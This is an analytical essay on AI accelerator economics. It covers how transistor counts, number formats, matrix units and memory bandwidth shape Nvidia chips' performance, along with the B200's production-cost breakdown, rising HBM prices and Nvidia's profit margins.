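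Holding the transistor count fixed is also the right method for estimating what a given design would cost on another process. Suppose a company has designed a chip for 5nm and then loses access to that process. It needs to know what the same circuits would cost at 7nm or 16nm, so the number of transistors on Nvidia's next product is irrelevant. CSET was asking a similar question about countries that can't make or buy leading-node chips.

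In the model, the silicon for any design costs 28% less at 5nm than at 16nm, whether it has 15.3 billion transistors or 90.7 billion, because doubling the count doubles the cost on both nodes. With a more realistic treatment of yield, the percentage saving depends on the transistor count. The P100 has 15.3 billion transistors on a 610 mm² die. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the die cost formula and negative binomial yield model used earlier give a cost of about $79 for this die at 16nm. At 5nm, with the model's density and the same defect rate, the same transistors fit on a 103 mm² die that costs about $30, a saving of 62%. The saving is larger than 28% because the smaller die wastes less of the wafer's edge and 90% of the dies work instead of 57%.

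A designer gets this extra saving only if the chip shrinks. Nvidia has instead kept its dies close to the largest size that lithography machines can expose, giving up most of the saving in return for more transistors. That was presumably a good trade, since customers were willing to pay far more for a faster chip than the silicon cost.

For the same reason, assuming a fixed transistor count gives a bad forecast of what the next chip will cost. At CSET's wafer prices, the P100's die, with 15.3 billion transistors, costs $56. Assuming the same transistor count at 5nm gives a cost of $40, while assuming the same die area gives $238. At the same wafer prices, the H100's silicon costs $318 and the B200's about $625, so the fixed-transistor forecast is too low by a factor of eight for the H100 and nearly sixteen for the B200.

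Assuming a fixed die area works better, but the predicted transistor count can still be too high or too low. At the density CSET's model assumes for 5nm, an 814 mm² die would hold 121 billion transistors, about 50% more than the H100 has. The same method predicts 119 billion for a chip with one 800 mm² die. The B200, the next 5nm-family chip, has 208 billion because it uses two dies.

A forecast of future chips therefore has to treat the number of dies as a separate variable. It can't assume that this number will keep doubling, because Nvidia reportedly cancelled a planned package with four dies, according to HWCooling. At a 3nm wafer price of $20,000, the silicon in Rubin's two large dies costs about $740. If Nvidia kept two dies of the same size and moved to 2nm, with the 15% density gain and $30,000 wafer price discussed earlier, the chip would have about 386 billion transistors and its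 silicon would cost $1,100. Four dies at 3nm would have 672 billion transistors, 74% more than the 2nm chip, and their silicon would cost about $1,470.

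## How transistors turn into computing speed

After adjusting for inflation, Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell Ultra chip, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016. By Epoch AI's figures, it delivers roughly 200 times the performance, or about 37 times as much per dollar. CSET's model can't account for most of that gain. Under the model, transistors cost only 28% less in the GB300's 5nm node family than in the P100's 16nm family, so a dollar buys 1.4 times as many.

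The GB300 has 13.6 times as many transistors as the P100 at 5.5 times the price, so it provides 2.5 times as many transistors per dollar of chip price. Each transistor also contributes about 15 times as much computing. Multiplying the two factors gives the 37-fold gain in computing per dollar.

The 2.5 differs from the 1.4 in CSET's model because silicon is a small part of the purchase price, as the next section explains. The factor of 15 is larger, and the model omits it.

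(The 200 implies a P100 speed of about 18.7 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which matches a slower version that Nvidia sold as a plug-in card. Against the 21.2 trillion of the faster P100, used below, the GB300's advantage is 177 times.)

### More arithmetic from each transistor

Clock speed explains very little of this. The P100 runs at up to 1.48 billion cycles per second, and the H100's peak arithmetic speed corresponds to about 1.83 billion, an increase of 24% in six years. Arithmetic per cycle grew far more, from about 14,000 16-bit operations on the P100 (one for every 1.1 million transistors) to about 550,000 on the H100 (one for every 150,000 transistors).

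Most of that improvement came from matrix units, which Nvidia calls Tensor Cores and introduced with the V100. An ordinary arithmetic unit carries out one multiply-add per instruction. It fetches two numbers to multiply and a running total, then stores the new total. Multiplying two 4×4 matrices this way takes 64 multiply-adds and 192 fetches. A matrix unit does the whole job with one instruction and fetches each number once, for a total of 48 fetches. For n×n matrices, it cuts fetches by a factor of n, so larger matrix units reduce fetches more. Each multiply-add then needs less wiring, power and control circuitry, so the chip can do more arithmetic.

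Nvidia also made room on its data-centre chips by removing many of the units that draw graphics (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026, *AWS Challenger*). It has replaced them with hardware for AI, such as a unit in Hopper that moves blocks of data and a special memory in Blackwell for running totals.

Even now, arithmetic takes up little of the die. A bare 16-bit multiply-add circuit needs roughly ten thousand transistors, and the H100 has about 300,000 for each multiply-add it can perform per cycle. Much of the rest stores numbers or moves them. The hard part of adding more multipliers is keeping them supplied with data.

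#### Smaller numbers

The next gain came from using fewer bits for each number, which shrinks the multiplier much faster than it shrinks the number. A 16-bit number on these chips has 11 significant binary digits, so multiplying two such numbers by long multiplication takes 11 × 11 = 121 one-digit products. The usual 8-bit format has four significant digits and needs 16 products, and the 4-bit format has two and needs four.

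The wires and memory that carry the numbers shrink only in proportion to the bits, so halving the number of bits usually just doubles a chip's speed. The GB200, the previous version of Blackwell, performs 2.5 quadrillion operations per second at 16 bits, 5 quadrillion at 8 and 10 quadrillion at 4. The GB300 is just as fast at 16 and 8 bits but reaches 15 quadrillion at 4.

This reduces precision. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so software gives each small group of numbers a shared scale factor, and developers have to check that the model still works. Neural networks often work at such low precision, but scientific simulations generally don't. Many simulations need 64-bit arithmetic, and the GB300 is slower at that than the P100, with about 1.3 trillion operations per second against 5.3 trillion.

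Nvidia's published speeds sometimes include another doubling from sparsity. Since the A100, its matrix units have been able to skip multiplications by zero if two of every four numbers in a model's weights are zero. A developer has to prune the model to fit that pattern, and many don't. According to slides from Dally, the H100 performs 2 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second without sparsity and 4 quadrillion with it. The figure of 15 quadrillion for the GB300 doesn't include the doubling from sparsity.

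### Dally's thousandfold gain

Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, has divided a longer run of progress into factors like these. NVIDIA's *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023) starts from the K20X of 2012, which performed 3.94 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers, and ends with the H100's 4,000 trillion on 8-bit numbers. That is a thousandfold gain in ten years. Dally later extended the comparison to the B200 in slides for the National Academies:

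| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller number formats | × 16 | × 32 |
| Complex instructions, mainly matrix units | × 12.5 | × 12.5 |
| Process technology | × 2.5 | × 3 |
| Sparsity | × 2 | × 2 |
| More silicon | | × 2 |
| Product | × 1,000 | × 4,800 |

Dally credits the move from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers with a 16-fold gain, although the numbers are only four times shorter. This is presumably because a multiplier's size is roughly proportional to the square of the number of bits. In the later slides, efficiency improves 1,250-fold, compared with about 5,000-fold for speed, so the B200 must draw about four times as much power as the K20X. The list of factors doesn't show this increase in power.

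*Heeding Huang's Law*, Merritt's account of the 2023 talk for Nvidia itself, contrasts this progress with an earlier generation's reliance on the physics of smaller chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Outlines Jensen 'Huang's Law' of Computing* concludes that process shrinks had little effect. The Next Platform attributes the 2.5-fold gain to process shrinks and higher clock speeds together.

Manufacturing contributed more than the factor of 2.5 in Dally's first list. The H100 has 11 times as many transistors as the K20X, which has essentially the same 7.1-billion-transistor die as the K40. The list has no factor for those extra transistors, although they make up most of the H100's arithmetic units. If manufacturing had contributed only a factor of 2.5, an H100 made at 28nm would be 40% as fast as the real one. But at the density Nvidia achieved at 28nm, that chip would need about 6,000 mm² of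 silicon, seven times the reticle limit.

Dally's factor of 2.5 more likely measures how much a newer process improves the speed or energy use of a given circuit, while the 12.5 for complex instructions includes the benefit of fitting more circuits. Counting transistors first instead splits the thousandfold gain into 11 times as many transistors, each doing 90 times as much. By Dally's figures, number formats and sparsity account for a factor of 32 of that 90, which leaves only a factor of 2.8 for better instructions and faster clocks.

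Both splits show how much of the gain will be hard to repeat. Nvidia can introduce this kind of sparsity only once. A 4-bit number can be halved only twice more, to 2 bits and then to a single bit, which has just two possible values. A forecaster can ask how much of each source remains instead of extrapolating from the total gain, as with the spare area on Moore's memory chips in 1975.

### Adjusting for the number of bits

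Dally's thousandfold gain compares 32-bit operations with 8-bit ones, so part of it comes from using shorter numbers. Total Processing Performance (TPP), which Epoch AI uses, corrects for this by multiplying peak operations per second by the number of bits in each number. The H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 2,000 trillion 8-bit ones, and its TPP is 16,000 trillion bit-operations per second either way. The K20X's TPP, in the same unit, is 3.94 × 32 = 126 trillion, so the gain shrinks to 127-fold. Correcting for the shorter numbers accounts for a factor of four of the difference, and leaving out sparsity accounts for a factor of two.

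The choice of measure matters as much for the P100 and GB300. The last column divides each gain by the 5.5-fold rise in price:

| Measure | P100 | GB300 | Gain | Gain per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per second, fastest format on each chip | 21.2 trillion (16-bit) | 15,000 trillion (4-bit) | 708 | 129 |
| TPP | 339 | 60,000 | 177 | 32 |
| 16-bit operations per second | 21.2 trillion | 2,500 trillion | 118 | 21 |
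| Memory bandwidth | 0.72 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 11 | 2 |

TPP is a reasonable way to compare hardware across many years, since using shorter numbers doesn't raise it unless the chip speeds up more than in proportion. But it doesn't predict what any particular buyer will gain. The gain in speed is the full 708-fold, four times what TPP indicates, for a buyer whose model works equally well with 4-bit numbers. It falls to 118-fold if the model needs 16 bits, which is less than TPP indicates because the GB300 is unusually fast at 4 bits.

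Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads data from its memory, has improved much less than the other measures, but it is the one that matters for some important work, as discussed below.

### The accelerator wall

If much of the gain comes from design tricks that work only once, progress should slow when transistors stop improving. In *The Accelerator Wall*, Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019) estimated how much further specialized chips could improve. They assumed that 5nm would be the last process node and estimated the best chip it would allow.

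#### From area and node to transistors

They began with datasheets for 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs and fitted a curve for the number of transistors:

transistors = 4.99 billion × (A / N²)^0.877,

where A is the area of the die in square millimetres and N is the number in the node's name. If features really were N nanometres wide, A / N² would be proportional to how many fit on the die. The exponent is below one because designers of larger chips find it harder to use all the space. Doubling the area raises the count by 84%, not 100%.

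Applied to Nvidia's chips, with the two dies of the B200 and Rubin each taken as 800 mm² and calculated separately, the formula gives:

| Chip | N | Predicted transistors | Actual transistors |
|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 16 | 10.7 billion | 15.3 billion |
| V100 | 12 | 22.8 billion | 21.1 billion |
| A100 | 7 | 59 billion | 54.2 billion |
| H100 | 5 | 106 billion | 80 billion |
| B200 | 5 | 209 billion | 208 billion |
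| Rubin | 3 | 511 billion | 336 billion |

The formula predicts transistor counts well down to 5nm for a curve with two fitted constants, though its near-perfect result for the B200 is partly luck. It fails for Rubin. By the formula, moving from 5nm to 3nm multiplies the number of transistors on a die by 2.45, but Rubin has only 1.62 times as many as the B200. The sizes in node names have shrunk faster than the features they once measured. Even at 5nm the choice of name matters, since calling the H100's process 4nm raises the prediction to 157 billion transistors.

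#### How many transistors the power supply allows

A chip may hold more transistors than it can run without overheating. Fuchs and Wentzlaff therefore fitted a second set of curves, for the number of transistors times the clock speed at a given power. For processes from 10nm to 5nm the curve is

transistors (billions) × clock speed (GHz) = 2.15 × P^0.402,

where P is the chip's power limit in watts. At 800 watts and 1 GHz, it allows about 32 billion active transistors. An 800 mm² die at 5nm has room for 104 billion, so the power limit cuts its throughput by about 70%.

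This curve was much too pessimistic. At the H100's 700 watts, it gives a product of about 30 (billions of transistors times clock speed in GHz). The H100 actually has 80 billion transistors and reaches 1.83 GHz, so its product is 146, nearly five times as high. Fuchs and Wentzlaff had to project the curve because hardly any chips on those processes existed in 2018. The curve may also fit AI chips poorly, since many of their transistors are in memory and switch less often than those in the busiest parts of a CPU.

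#### Separating scaling from specialization

With a physical model in hand, they could divide any chip's improvement into two parts:

reported gain = gain from better physical resources × gain from specialization.

The model predicts the physical part from the node, area, power and clock speed. The rest, called the "chip specialization return", is attributed to better designs, software and algorithms. If a chip's physical resources should make it 8 times as fast but it runs 10 times as fast, its return is 1.25.

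They applied this to four kinds of chip and then projected how much further each could improve at 5nm:

| Kind of chip | Gain in performance so far | Part due to specialization | Further gain at 5nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin-mining chips | 600-fold | about 2-fold | 2- to 20-fold |
| Video decoders | 64-fold | none for the best chips | 3- to 130-fold |
| GPUs drawing game graphics | 16-fold | 1.0- to 1.6-fold | 1.4- to 2.5-fold |
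| Neural networks on FPGAs | 22.5-fold | up to 6-fold | 2.1- to 3.4-fold |

An FPGA is a chip whose circuits a customer can rearrange after manufacture. Fuchs and Wentzlaff got the last column by plotting performance against physical capability, drawing a line through the best chips, and extending it to the most capable 5nm chip their model allowed. For the high figures, they assumed that performance keeps rising in proportion to physical capability, and for the low ones, that it rises with the logarithm of that capability.

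The Bitcoin chips are the clearest example. Miners moved from CPUs to GPUs, then FPGAs, then chips designed only for mining, which were up to 600,000 times as fast per square millimetre as the original CPU. The return from specialization jumped with each new kind of chip. But once every miner used dedicated chips, almost all further progress came from newer manufacturing processes, because there is a limited number of ways to lay out one fixed calculation.

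A post on the blog of SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, calls this "computational confinement". The post adds that GPU graphics have a related problem because they improve mainly by adding parallel units, which need more transistors and eventually more power than the chip can use.

#### What happened after 2019

The projections didn't cover GPUs running neural networks, so they can't be checked directly against later AI chips. Still, the H100, a single die in the 5nm family, performs eight times as many 16-bit operations per second as the V100, which was Nvidia's best AI chip at the time of the projections. That gain is more than double the highest ceiling in the table for either GPUs or neural networks. At 8 bits, the H100 is sixteen times as fast as the V100 at 16 bits.

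Several assumptions behind the GPU projection failed. It allowed 345 watts, but the H100 draws up to 700. Nvidia then used more than one die in the B200 and a process more advanced than 5nm in Rubin. Smaller number formats also changed the calculation that chips perform. AI developers can change a model to suit the chip, whereas Bitcoin miners can't round off a hash, because one wrong bit makes it useless.

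Their account of specialization has done better than their ceilings. Holding the format at 16 bits and dividing each gain in speed by the gain in transistors gives a rough version of their return:

| Step | Speed | Transistors | Speed per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|
| P100 to V100 | × 5.9 | × 1.38 | × 4.3 |
| V100 to A100 | × 2.5 | × 2.57 | × 0.97 |
| A100 to H100 | × 3.2 | × 1.48 | × 2.2 |
| H100 to GB300 | × 2.5 | × 2.60 | × 0.96 |

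The V100's matrix units account for about two of the three doublings in speed per transistor since 2016. The H100 raised speed per transistor another 2.2-fold, but a higher clock speed and fewer disabled cores explain a factor of about 1.4 of that gain. From the H100 to the GB300, 16-bit speed grew slightly less than the number of transistors. This is close to the pattern Fuchs and Wentzlaff described, in which a new kind of hardware brings a large one-time gain and later improvement depends on more silicon.

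The model's method of separating the gains is useful to forecasters, but the model's ceiling depended on a guess that scaling would end at 5nm.

### Why peak speed is a poor measure of output

All these figures are peak speeds, which a chip reaches only if its arithmetic units never wait for data. When a language model generates text, those units are idle most of the time, waiting for data.

Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters stored as 8-bit numbers, or 70 GB, and runs on one H100. To produce a token, which is a word or part of one, the chip has to read every parameter from memory. At the H100's 3.35 TB per second, that takes 21 milliseconds. The arithmetic, at two operations per parameter, takes 0.07 milliseconds at peak speed. With one user, the arithmetic units are busy 0.3% of the time, and a chip with ten times the FLOP/s and the same memory bandwidth would produce tokens no faster.

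Serving many users together helps because the chip can read each parameter once and use it for everyone. In this example, about 300 users would keep the arithmetic units busy. But the chip also has to store each user's conversation, and the 70 GB of parameters leave only 10 GB of the H100's memory for that.

Comparing Nvidia's H200 with the H100 nearly isolates the effect of memory, since the two chips have the same logic die and peak speed. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the H200 with 141 GB of memory and 4.8 TB per second of bandwidth. Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* reports that it delivers up to 1.9 times the throughput of the H100 on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Its bandwidth is only 1.43 times the H100's, so the rest of the gain probably comes from the larger memory, which allows more users at once. A forecast based on transistors or FLOP/s would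 predict no gain from the H100 to the H200.

Peak speed predicts measured performance better when two chips are otherwise similar. The GB300 has 1.5 times the peak 4-bit speed of the GB200, and GamesBeat's *Nvidia Blackwell Ultra sets reasoning records in MLPerf debut* reports up to 1.4 times the measured throughput on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model.

#### What AI agents need

Agents, which carry out long tasks by calling a model repeatedly, make the problem worse. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, write that such work now dominates the traffic of AI services. An agent's history grows with each step, and the chip stores a record of it, called the key-value cache, to avoid reprocessing it all. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the cache for a history of 100,000 tokens takes up about 16 GB at 8 bits. One H100 holding the model has no room for a cache of that size, and an H200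 has room for four. The chip must also read each agent's own cache for every new token, so serving more agents together doesn't reduce the amount of cache it reads per agent.

Operators get around this by spreading a model over many chips, so the links between chips matter too. Nvidia sells the GB300 and Rubin in racks of 72 linked chips partly for this reason.

Benchmarks have started to imitate this work. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology and Datasets* describes a test built from real sessions with the coding agent Claude Code that users agreed to share. The test leaves out the prompts and code but keeps the length and timing of each request, the repeated parts of the history, and the branches where an agent starts helper agents.

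Gains between generations can be much larger on such tests than TPP suggests. *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* (Mujtaba) reports a 20-fold gain on another agent benchmark, where TPP would suggest less than fourfold. Rubin has 1.62 times as many transistors as the B200, and *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that its gain is up to twofold in training and more than tenfold in agent throughput per watt. An earlier post, *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026), reports a gain over the GB300 of up to 30-fold per megawatt on agentic coding.

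Nvidia chose which results to advertise, and its "up to" figures depend heavily on how fast each user needs an answer. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) gives two results for the same Rubin system. With 1,536 requests at once, it produced 48,929 tokens per second in total but only 32 for each user. With five requests, it produced 161 per user and 804 in total. Total output therefore differed by a factor of 61. A newer system can have a very large advantage at a speed that an older one can barely reach, and a much smaller advantage at other speeds.

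### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

Forecasters still need one number per chip to add up the world's capacity. Epoch AI introduced its Inference Performance Index for that purpose in November 2026. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips by their memory and communication with other chips as well as by FLOP/s. The index is in GB300 equivalents, so a chip with a score of 0.2 does a fifth of the inference work of a GB300. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) explains that gains in inference can be much larger than raw speed suggests.

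Multiplying each chip's score by the number sold gives total capacity. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) reports that capacity to run agents rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, counting all chips sold to date. The same chips' combined 8-bit computing speed rose only 2.6-fold.

If the older stock counts as one unit of both 8-bit computing speed and agent capacity, the year's sales added 1.6 units of speed and 3.6 units of agent capacity. The new chips could therefore do 2.25 times as much agent work per unit of speed as the older chips. A forecaster who used FLOP/s alone would have underestimated the growth in capacity by more than 40%.

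Extending the 4.6-fold growth into later years could be a mistake in the other direction, because part of it came from better chips becoming a larger share of the total. If computing speed grows 2.6-fold again but the chips sold do no more agent work per unit of speed than the previous year's, agent capacity would grow about threefold. To reach 4.6 again, the new chips would have to do about 1.8 times as much agent work per unit of speed. Rubin chips might do that if Nvidia's measurements hold up in ordinary use, but the gain would apply only to Rubin's share of that year's sales.

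An index like this also depends on the workload it measures. A score for running agents is a poor guide to training performance, where Rubin's advantage is far smaller, and a change in how agents use memory could alter the chips' ranking. SemiAnalysis also counts more than 50 improvements to public inference software that its agent benchmark prompted within months. Such improvements can raise the output of chips already installed.

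Even the faster growth rate may not keep up with demand. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimates that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them.

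## Memory, packaging and profit margins

The two logic dies in Nvidia's B200 account for about 14% of the chip's production cost and between 2% and 3% of its price. Wafer prices, yields and transistor densities mostly affect that 14%. Memory and packaging account for most of the remaining production cost, and most of the price is profit.

### What a B200 costs to make

Epoch AI's *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates a range of $5,700–7,300 for the total production cost.

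| Part | Cost | Share of production cost | Share of a $37,000 price |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | $2,900 | 45% | 7.8% |
| Advanced packaging | $1,100 | 17% | 3.0% |
| Parts lost in failed packages | $1,000 | 16% | 2.7% |
| Two logic dies | $900 | 14% | 2.4% |
| Circuit board, power delivery, assembly and testing | $500 | 8% | 1.4% |
| Total | $6,400 | 100% | 17% |

The $37,000 price comes from Epoch AI's data on chip sales. According to Tom's Hardware, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, gave a range of $30,000–40,000 when Blackwell was new, and later said that prices would vary because Nvidia wouldn't sell just the chip.

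For the logic dies, Epoch AI assumes a $17,000 wafer and a yield between 40% and 70%, most likely 60%. With 64 dies per wafer, as in the earlier example, a 60% yield gives $443 per die and $885 for the pair. Across the full range of yields, the pair costs between about $760 and $1,330, which is less than the memory. The memory is 192 GB of HBM3E at $14–17 per gigabyte, or roughly $2,700–3,300.

TSMC doesn't publish its packaging prices, so Epoch AI used the company's revenue to estimate the cost of packaging a B200. It estimated how much of that revenue comes from advanced packaging, attributed 70–85% of this to CoWoS, and gave Nvidia a share based on its 63–70% of CoWoS capacity. It raised that share by up to 30% because Blackwell's packages are large and complicated. Dividing the result by 4.5–5.0 million Blackwell chips gives about $1,100 for each B200.

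A bottom-up calculation gives a similar figure. Epoch AI prices a wafer of CoWoS-L, the version Blackwell uses, at $17,000, the same as the logic wafer. The B200's two dies and eight memory stacks cover about 2,570 mm². By the usual formula, 14 packages of that size fit on a wafer, at about $1,210 each. Packaging costs more than the logic dies mainly because so few packages fit on a wafer.

The cost of failed packages is the least certain part of the $6,400 estimate. Each failure wastes $3,800 of dies and memory. Epoch AI allows for packaging yields from 65% to 95%, and the earlier formula for assembly losses gives a loss of about $2,050 per good chip at the low end and $200 at the high end. At the yield above 98% that Chen reported for CoWoS in 2026, the loss would be less than $80 and the chip would cost about $5,500. The $6,400 estimate therefore includes the cost of some early production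 problems that TSMC has probably since fixed.

#### A 30% rise in wafer prices

If TSMC raised the price of the logic wafer by 30%, to $22,100, the two dies would cost $270 more, and the dies lost in failed packages would add about $70. Production cost would rise by $340, or 5%. In CSET's model, the same 30% increase would raise the production cost of a 5nm chip by 22%, because that model leaves out HBM and ties packaging costs to wafer prices.

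The effect on the buyer depends on how Nvidia sets its prices. If Nvidia passes on exactly $340, the price of a $37,000 chip rises by 0.9%. If it keeps the same percentage margin, the price rises by 5%, or almost $2,000. Nvidia could also absorb the $340 and still keep more than 80% of the price.

### Memory's growing share

The B200's cost breakdown is not unusual. Epoch AI estimated component costs for all the AI chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, weighted by production. Memory's share rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while logic stayed at 13–14% and packaging fell from 19% to 15%. If every component's cost were at one end or the other of its estimated range, memory's share in late 2025 could be as low as 54% or as high as 73%. Total component spending grew from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

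Memory's 63% share of cost is higher than the 45% in the B200 table for two reasons. First, the 63% includes memory destroyed in failed packages. Counting that memory would alone raise the B200's share to 57%. Second, chips now carry more memory. The B300 has 288 GB, 50% more than the B200, with the same amount of logic. Assuming a 90% packaging yield and a 30% higher packaging price, memory would make up 62% of the B300's cost.

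HBM prices moved little in 2026 but are expected to jump in 2027. The industry sells HBM mostly through yearly contracts (快科技, *三星HBM4报价超前代3倍*, 2026), so 2026 prices were mostly set before that year's memory shortage. The same article puts the current price of HBM3E at about $12 per gigabyte, slightly less than Epoch AI assumed. For HBM4, the next generation, Samsung is asking about $32 per gigabyte for 2027. TrendForce forecasts that the average price across all HBM will rise 121%, from about $14 per gigabyte in 2026 to $31 in 2027 (권, *삼성전자 HBM, 내년 '1위' 올라서나…10월 가격 협상도 주도*, 2026).

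Part of that increase comes from customers moving to the more expensive HBM4. TrendForce expects the price of HBM3E itself to rise 50–70%, from $12 now to $18–20 in 2027. A forecaster should use the HBM3E increase for a chip that keeps HBM3E and the HBM4 price for a new design.

Nvidia's Rubin carries 288 GB of HBM4, which costs about $9,200 at $32 per gigabyte. That is more than Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of an entire B200. Wccftech's *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million* reports a higher forecast of $53 per gigabyte, which would raise Rubin's memory cost to $15,300. Rubin's two logic dies cost $740–1,060 at a 3nm wafer price of $20,000, depending on the yield assumed.

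Ordinary memory (DRAM) became more expensive sooner. Culpium reported that makers raised prices by 65–90% in the first quarter of 2026 alone. Wccftech relays a Morgan Stanley estimate that the memory outside the GPUs in a Rubin rack costs $2 million, up 435% in a year. Some of that rise may come from the rack holding more memory. A rack has 72 Rubin chips, so this is almost $28,000 per chip. Even at $53 per gigabyte, the HBM in the rack would cost only about $1.1 million. A model of chip costs leaves out the memory outside the GPUs, which the buyer still has to pay for.

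### Why HBM prices follow ordinary memory prices

HBM stacks consist of DRAM chips, so HBM and ordinary memory come from the same factories. A maker with a limited number of wafers can therefore choose which to sell. Micron has said that HBM3E takes about three times as much wafer capacity per gigabyte as ordinary DDR5 memory. If t is this ratio and s is the extra cost per gigabyte of stacking and testing, then a maker earns the same from either product when

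HBM price = t × ordinary DRAM price + s.

Suppose t is 3 and s is $3. When ordinary memory sells for $3 per gigabyte, HBM has to sell for $12 to be worth making. If ordinary memory rises to $9, HBM has to sell for $30. The prices are invented, but they show how a shortage of memory for phones and laptops can more than double the price of HBM even if the cost of making it stays the same.

The evidence from 2026 fits this explanation. *SK Hynix's HBM paradox* (Li, 2026) reported in July that the surge in DDR5 prices had strengthened the company's bargaining position over HBM4. In October SK hynix finished negotiating its main 2027 contracts. *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영"* (박, 2026) reports that its finance chief expects the new prices to narrow the gap in profitability between ordinary DRAM and HBM, which had apparently become the less profitable of the two. Because HBM contracts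 last a year, the price of ordinary memory is a useful early signal of the following year's HBM prices.

Stacking also lowers yield because, as with packages, one bad attachment ruins the whole stack. If each layer attaches successfully 99% of the time, 92% of 8-layer stacks and 89% of 12-layer stacks work, so the taller stack costs about 4% more per working gigabyte. At 97% per layer, it costs 13% more. These percentages are only illustrations, because memory makers keep their stack yields secret. HBM4 is also more complicated, since SK hynix now uses TSMC's advanced logic process for the die at the bottom of each stack. *HBM prices set to double in 2027* (Han, 2026) lists higher production costs among the reasons for the coming price rise, along with demand for Rubin and long-term contracts that tie up DRAM capacity.

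Most of the increase is probably profit, however. SK hynix reported an operating margin of 80% for the third quarter of 2026, so only a fifth of its revenue went on costs. Nvidia's production costs therefore include large profits for its suppliers. If the shortage ended, memory makers could cut their prices a long way and still cover their costs.

Shortages can ease quickly, as happened with packaging. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four large AI chip designers used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS capacity. TSMC then expanded capacity, and memory became the main bottleneck. AI chip designers already buy about 90% of HBM, which leaves them less room to get more by outbidding other customers. They use only about a tenth of the world's leading-edge logic wafers, so they can more easily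 outbid phone and laptop makers for those.

### How Nvidia keeps a 75% margin

Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8% in the quarter that ended in October 2026, compared with 73.4% a year earlier. At a 75% margin, a product sells for four times what it costs to make. The B200's margin is higher, at more than 80%, because Nvidia sells most of its chips inside servers and racks and probably earns less on the other parts.

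Research takes up little of this margin. Nvidia's operating expenses, which include the cost of designing chips and writing software, were $9.2 billion in that quarter, or 8% of its $115.8 billion revenue. Its operating profit was 67% of revenue.

Nvidia can charge so much partly because a slower chip does less work with the same power, networking and building space. Suppose these cost $20,000 per chip over its life, and a competing chip is half as fast as Nvidia's and sells for $10,000. Two of the competing chips match one of Nvidia's and cost $60,000 in total, including power, networking and space. Nvidia can therefore charge up to $40,000, four times the competitor's price for twice the speed. SemiAnalysis made a similar argument around Blackwell's launch. It put the H100's gross margin above 85% and wrote that Nvidia's advantage in performance and total cost of ownership held against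 every competitor except Google's TPU. Customers who have written software for Nvidia's chips would also have to pay to adapt it if they switched.

The shortage of chips adds to this power. Kumar (2026) argues in *The AI economy could crash on mounting chip costs* that excess demand is the main reason chip prices are rising, ahead of manufacturing costs. A competitor can't take many customers by cutting its price if it can't get the memory and packaging to make more chips. Nvidia has reserved a great deal of both, and its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

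Nvidia's size apparently gets it cheaper memory too. The investment bank Cantor estimates that SK hynix charges Nvidia $32 per gigabyte for HBM4, Broadcom $36 and AMD $40, as reported in *"HBM4 헐값이라더니"…美 IB가 본 SK하이닉스 가격은 달랐다* (박, 2026). At those prices, AMD would pay about $2,300 more than Nvidia for the 288 GB of HBM4 on a chip.

Expensive memory now threatens Nvidia's gross margin, if not its total profit. Nvidia expects a gross margin of 71–72% in the next quarter. Production costs would then rise from 25.2% of revenue to about 28.5%, as they would if unit costs rose 13% and prices stayed the same. Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing strategy for the fiscal year that begins in early 2027.

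Nvidia's profit margin can fall without any loss of pricing power. Suppose a chip costs $10,000 to make and sells for $40,000, and the price of its 288 GB of memory then rises by $18 per gigabyte, which adds about $5,200 to the cost. If Nvidia raises the chip's price by the same amount, its profit per chip stays at $30,000 but its margin falls from 75% to 66%. To keep the margin at 75%, it would have to raise the price by almost $21,000. Anyone forecasting chip prices has to choose between assuming a constant profit per chip and assuming a constant margin, and that choice affects the forecast more than any plausible error in the price of a logic wafer.

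### Chips that Google and Amazon build for themselves

Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips look much cheaper than Nvidia's. Epoch AI's sales data allow a comparison in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100:

| Chip | Price or cost per chip | H100-equivalents | Dollars per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200, selling price | $37,000 | 2.53 | $14,600 |
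| AMD MI355X, selling price | $27,500 | 2.54 | $10,800 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | $4,000 | 0.67 | $5,900 |
| Google TPU v7 | $11,700 | 2.33 | $5,000 |
| Nvidia B200, production cost | $6,400 | 2.53 | $2,500 |

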